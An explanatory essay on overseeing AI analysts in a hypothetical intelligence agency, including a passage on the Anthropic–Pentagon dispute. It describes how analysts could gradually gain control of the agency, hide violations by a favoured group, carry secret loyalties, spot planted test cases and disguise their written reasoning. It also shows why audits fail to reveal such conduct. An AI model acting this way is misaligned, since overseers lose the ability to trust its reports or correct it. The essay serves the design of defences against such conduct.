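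Random audits work much better in a small pool. The example has 1 million daily actions involving advanced chips or controlled biological materials. If the agency used all 500,000 audits on these actions, random selection would give it a 50 per cent chance of examining any given violation among them. That is about the same chance as its monitor and reviewers achieved across the whole economy, without having to trust the monitor.

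Few governments could afford so many auditors. With 500 reviewers each examining 20 actions a day, the chance falls to 1 per cent. The agency would still need AI systems to choose most of the cases its reviewers see.

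## Keeping the AI analysts honest

An AI analyst that chooses which cases the reviewers see largely decides what the agency knows, however good it is at detection.

### How analysts could gain power without breaking a rule

Suppose the agency's AI analysts pursue something the agency does not want. They cannot arrest anyone, spend money or change the law, but they could still end up running much of the agency through a series of changes that its officers approve, each for a sensible reason.

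The officers first let the analysts discard most of the data, because people cannot read a billion records a day. Discarding records is the analysts' job, so no rule forbids it, and many of the choices are matters of judgment. Suppose 40 companies look equally suspicious every month and the officers have time to investigate ten. If an honest analyst picks ten at random each month, a given company escapes for a whole year with probability 0.75^12, or about 3 per cent. On average, slightly more than one of the 40 will escape by luck, so an analyst that deliberately protected one company could leave the same record as an honest one.

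After a few years, only the AI analysts have the full picture, because they read everything while each officer knows one area, such as shipping or chemicals. An officer who doubts a summary can look up the documents it cites, but she can't tell whether the analyst weighed them properly against thousands of others she has never seen. If officers overrule the analysts and turn out to be wrong a few times, overruling the analysts will start to look reckless.

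The director then asks the analysts for advice, first about companies and later about the agency itself, including which teams to expand, which employees might be leaking, and which model to buy next. The answers affect who watches the analysts. They might recommend moving money from audits to data collection and point out, truthfully, that the audits have found almost nothing. They might also list an official who distrusts them as a security risk and cite accurate evidence of his debts.

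By this stage the agency has left many human posts unfilled. A minister could still order the AI analysts to be shut down, but would not know the next morning which threats the country faced.

None of these steps requires a lie or even a plan. A model rewarded in training for summaries that officers liked might drift in the same direction. The steps would also look the same if the analysts were honest and the officers were right to rely on them. The officers would find out which kind of analyst they had only when its aims conflicted with theirs, and they might not find out even then.

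*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related danger inside AI companies. A system that covertly pursues its own goals could gain access and resources unnoticed while it automates the company's research. The scenario concerns AI developers, but an intelligence agency is at least as closed to outsiders.

### Why the laboratory's checks weaken

Unlike a developer, the agency has no complete record of what the watched parties did, so it cannot score its analysts against one. It knows only how many violations they reported. If they reported R and missed M, the share they caught is

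R / (R + M).

If the AI analysts report 60 violations and miss M others, the share they report is 100 per cent when M is zero and 6 per cent when M is 940. The agency's annual report would look the same in both cases. The agency may discover some missed violations later, but it might never learn of a secret project that fails or quietly stops, and a catastrophic attack would reveal the missed violation too late.

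Human analysts used to provide a rough, accidental check on each other. One would remember a company from an old case, or complain over lunch that a good lead had gone nowhere. The agency loses these checks when it replaces them with AI, and the remaining human reviewers see only what the AI analysts select.

AI developers have a similar difficulty, because nobody has verified that the models they use as overseers are aligned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that human operators may struggle to understand such a system, and makes finding ways to verify it a research priority. Developers can at least study the model's training data and parameters, while an agency that bought its AI analysts may have neither.

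### Hidden loyalties

An analyst might also serve another person's aims. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) distinguishes singular loyalty, where an AI system openly puts one leader's orders above everything else, from secret loyalty, where it appears to serve an institution while working for someone else.

Forethought considers a senior executive at a leading AI company the most likely source of a secret loyalty, though an official, an employee or a foreign government could also be responsible. The executive might first replace the company's researchers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on to later ones. If a government tested the final model before buying it, other very capable systems would already have prepared that model to pass.

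In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's military personnel rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. Conspirators hack the adviser and use it to tell them all at once that a coup already has the army's support. The agency could face a similar but less obvious problem if the director, the police and the foreign ministry all consulted copies of the same AI analyst. The three offices would seem to confirm a threat independently, even though they were all relying on the same source.

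Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that deceptive behaviour in existing models was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. Detection methods may also improve. The argument applies mainly to much more capable systems, and it is strongest where one developer is far ahead of its auditors.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that even a perfectly aligned system would be catastrophic if it loyally served someone staging a coup. Without being tampered with, an AI analyst could tell the agency's director the whole truth and follow every instruction, including one to find out which journalists had been talking to the opposition. The director would call it honest, but a court or parliament would want to know whether it was also honest with them.

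### Lessons from human guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guardians, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his 2007 Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Rules work only if someone enforces them, but the enforcers may break rules too, so they need enforcers of their own, and so on without end. Hurwicz suggested that the chain can stop if some people high enough up are honest out of conscience. They can keep the level below them honest, and that level can then do the same for the next.

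The laboratory's and the agency's chains of oversight both end with humans. The laboratory's auditors can look at whatever they like, but the agency's reviewers can't object on grounds of conscience to cases they never see.

*Preventive Repression* (2019), by the political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski, models an authoritarian ruler who relies on a security agency to stop opponents from organising. The agency can abuse its position through "politics", using its influence to take more for itself at the ruler's expense, or through "corruption", enriching itself in ways that take nothing from the ruler. Yet in the model, both the ruler and the agency are better off when politics is the only temptation, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power.

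A ruler would depend on AI analysts much as rulers depend on secret police. Both know more about threats than the people they report to, and their successes leave little evidence, because a prevented plot looks much like one that never existed. AI analysts could also be corrupt, as secret police can. An analyst loyal to its supplier might recommend buying more of the supplier's services, which would not much bother the director.

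The incentives carry over less well to AI analysts. Rulers can keep security chiefs loyal with money, promotion and the fear of prison, but nobody knows what would have the same effect on a misaligned model.

The difference between human officials and AI analysts is larger when the analysts are copies of one model. Suppose an unlawful scheme needs the cooperation of 50 officials, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it. The probability that all 50 cooperate is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. If 50 identical copies of a model with the same 5 per cent chance do the work instead, they will probably all refuse or all cooperate, so the probability that all 50 cooperate is closer to 95 per cent. The 8 per cent figure is probably too low, because real officials influence one another and many stay silent out of fear. But some do refuse. Forethought cites South Korea in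 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and believes this probably prevented something worse.

Using identical copies also helps the agency. If it catches one copy lying, it has good reason to suspect them all, and it can replace them without persuading anyone to resign. It can also give the same analyst the same case twice, with the analyst having no memory of the first run, which is impossible with a human official.

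Developers might restore some of the lost refusals by training models to reject unlawful orders. Forethought favours research on such "law-following" AI, though it accepts that someone would have to decide which laws count and what a system should do when the law is unclear. A government might also object to buying an AI analyst that can refuse its orders.

### AI in intelligence agencies today

There is little public evidence about the use of AI in intelligence work. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study published by Privacy International, had to rely on leaked documents, procurement requests and official statements. It focuses on the United Kingdom, and Privacy International campaigns against government surveillance.

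The study concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to gather and interpret vast amounts of public and private data. They can probably use it to analyse sentiment, map relationships between people, predict movements and identify targets. British law exempts the agencies from many rules that apply to other users of AI.

In 2024, the heads of the CIA and MI6 said their agencies used AI for tasks including summarising material and finding key information in large amounts of data. The hypothetical agency began with these same filtering tasks. If such a filter left out something important, outsiders would probably not hear about it.

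*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) explains that a shortage of human analysts used to limit mass surveillance. When Edward Snowden exposed the US National Security Agency's mass collection of data in 2013, the agency was gathering far more than it could analyse. Ball, a journalist who reported on the leak, says the only success it could show Congress was finding a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. He argues that existing language models could now do the missing analysis, leaving only policy and budgets to limit surveillance. He bases this on interviews, and his account of a government using such a system against protesters is hypothetical. If he is right about the models, an unplanned limit on government surveillance is disappearing.

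### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 raised the question of who may set limits on such work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis among the tasks for which American national security agencies used Claude. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) quoted Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, as saying that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

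The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* describes as typically reserved for American adversaries.

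Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

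The appeals court's reasoning bears directly on AI analysts. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found it reasonable to fear that lives might be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, whether or not Anthropic had bad intentions.

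The judges also considered the supplier's influence over the model, although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court's concern resembles the worry about hidden loyalties, but nothing in the ruling suggests that Claude had one.

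Both sides have a reasonable concern. Commanders need to know that their equipment will work, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the armed forces operate. But "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does, and Ball notes that American agencies can already legally buy bulk data about people. If a supplier can be excluded for objecting, other suppliers will have less reason to build in refusals. Seventeen former national security officials gave a similar warning in support of Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

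In any case, a supplier is poorly placed to prevent misuse of its model. Forethought observes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data, so a company may not know how its model is being used. It would be better for a legislature to decide in advance which orders an AI analyst must refuse. The agency would then know the limits before it bought the system, and they would not depend on one company's willingness to lose a contract.

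### Planted test cases

The agency could try to score its analysts by planting violations itself. Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that the weapon was fake. This measures how many planted weapons screeners catch and gives them practice with objects they rarely see.

The practice matters because people often miss rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search artificial images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found that short periods in which targets were frequent, with feedback, reduced such misses. The same method could help the agency's human reviewers, who would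 otherwise grow tired of false alarms.

Planted images, like a red team's trials, cover only the threats that somebody thought of. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover American investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. One had a mock explosive taped to his back, and images of bags would not have prepared the staff to look there.

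The possibility that AI analysts recognise the test matters more than lapses in their attention. A screener cannot easily tell a planted image from a real one, but a capable model might notice that a company invented for the test has unusually little history. A convincing fake would need records at banks and customs offices, so a few officials would need the power to insert false data into those records, and they would need to be watched too.

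Selective dishonesty is also hard to detect from an overall score. Suppose an honest analyst misses 1 per cent of violations, while a dishonest one misses the same share and also hides all violations by a favoured group that commits 1 per cent of them. In a representative test of 300 violations, the honest analyst would miss three on average and the dishonest one about six. But about one honest analyst in 12 would miss six or more by chance.

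Paired tests would reveal more. The agency could give an analyst the same file twice, changing only the name of the company or its owner, and see whether the suspicion score changes. Researchers use a similar method to detect discrimination in hiring. It suits AI analysts because the agency can keep them from remembering the first file. The agency has to guess whom the analyst might favour, but it could begin with the supplier, the governing party and the agency's own leaders.

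### Several independent suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments develop military AI using systems from several independent projects, so that one secret loyalty cannot spread through all of it. The agency could likewise use AI analysts from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier's model has an independent 5 per cent chance of a secret loyalty.

| Suppliers | Chance that every analyst is disloyal | Chance that at least one is disloyal |
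|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 14% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 23% |

The agency should investigate an alarm from any one analyst, as with the monitors of two rival states, so that a disloyal analyst cannot suppress another's alarm. But each new supplier makes it more likely that at least one analyst has a hidden loyalty, so no analyst should be able to act alone.

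Two analysts can also help the agency estimate what it is missing. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one analyst finds n₁ violations, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁n₂ / m.

If one analyst finds 60 violations and the other finds 50, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. The method assumes that the analysts search independently, but current models often make the same mistakes. If there are another 50 violations that neither analyst can recognise, the true total is 150 but the estimate is still 100.

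Having several suppliers makes the government less dependent on any one of them. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. But a government with eight suppliers can also more easily drop one that objects to an abuse. And everyone may choose the best analyst, as the military staff do in Forethought's scenario, which leaves the other analysts with little influence.

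### Separating analysis from enforcement

Democracies often separate intelligence work from the power to arrest. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, cannot arrest people and relies on the police to do so. The agency could likewise limit its analysts to presenting evidence and have a separate body decide whether to freeze an account or send inspectors. For military AI, Forethought suggests requiring approval from several senior officials, possibly with a veto for judges.

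The deciding body needs its own experts and, if it uses AI, a model from a different supplier. Otherwise one copy of a model could write the accusation and another could advise the judge. The AI analysts should also have no say in their own audits, the choice of their successors, or the careers of the people who oversee them. This would interrupt the steps by which they could come to run the agency.

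Separation protects people from false accusations much better than it protects the public from omissions, because a court can throw out a weak case but nobody appeals when an investigation never begins. Separation also takes time, and Forethought expects scrutiny to weaken in a crisis, when leaders may deploy AI systems under emergency powers.

### Outside access to the logs

Someone outside the agency has to see what the analysts saw to find omissions. Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of how the US government uses AI, with automatic warnings to oversight bodies such as a court or a congressional committee. It argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and create records that other AI systems can search.

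But the written reasoning may mislead the auditors. The Singapore Consensus notes that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and that some kinds of training may teach a model to disguise its real reasoning. Records of what the analyst did would be safer evidence. If the log shows that an analyst opened a company's file 30 times in a week but left the company out of every summary, an auditor has good reason to ask why.

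Logs cannot reveal a loyalty that an AI analyst has not yet acted on. To detect one, Forethought recommends "alignment audits", which search a model for hidden objectives. It wants independent auditors to have access to the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code used to train it. A mid-sized country may struggle to get this access from a foreign supplier, and researchers are still developing the audit methods.

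The auditors need independence as well. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies create two dedicated bodies to supervise the AI systems they use internally, and that they share key safety information with government agencies. A surveillance agency would need an overseer outside the executive, such as a parliamentary committee with security-cleared technical staff. The committee would need AI help to read all the logs, and that AI would need checking too, but a model that only searches records and has no say over enforcement has much less power to abuse. The logs would also contain private information about innocent people, which is a reason to keep the committee's staff small and record their searches.

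The agency could also keep a small human team that works without the AI analysts. Each month the team would pick an industry or region at random, investigate it from the original records, and compare its findings with the analysts' reports. The team would miss most hidden projects, but it would preserve the skills needed to run the agency if the analysts had to be switched off. Its members would also learn about the country without relying on AI systems to select what they see.
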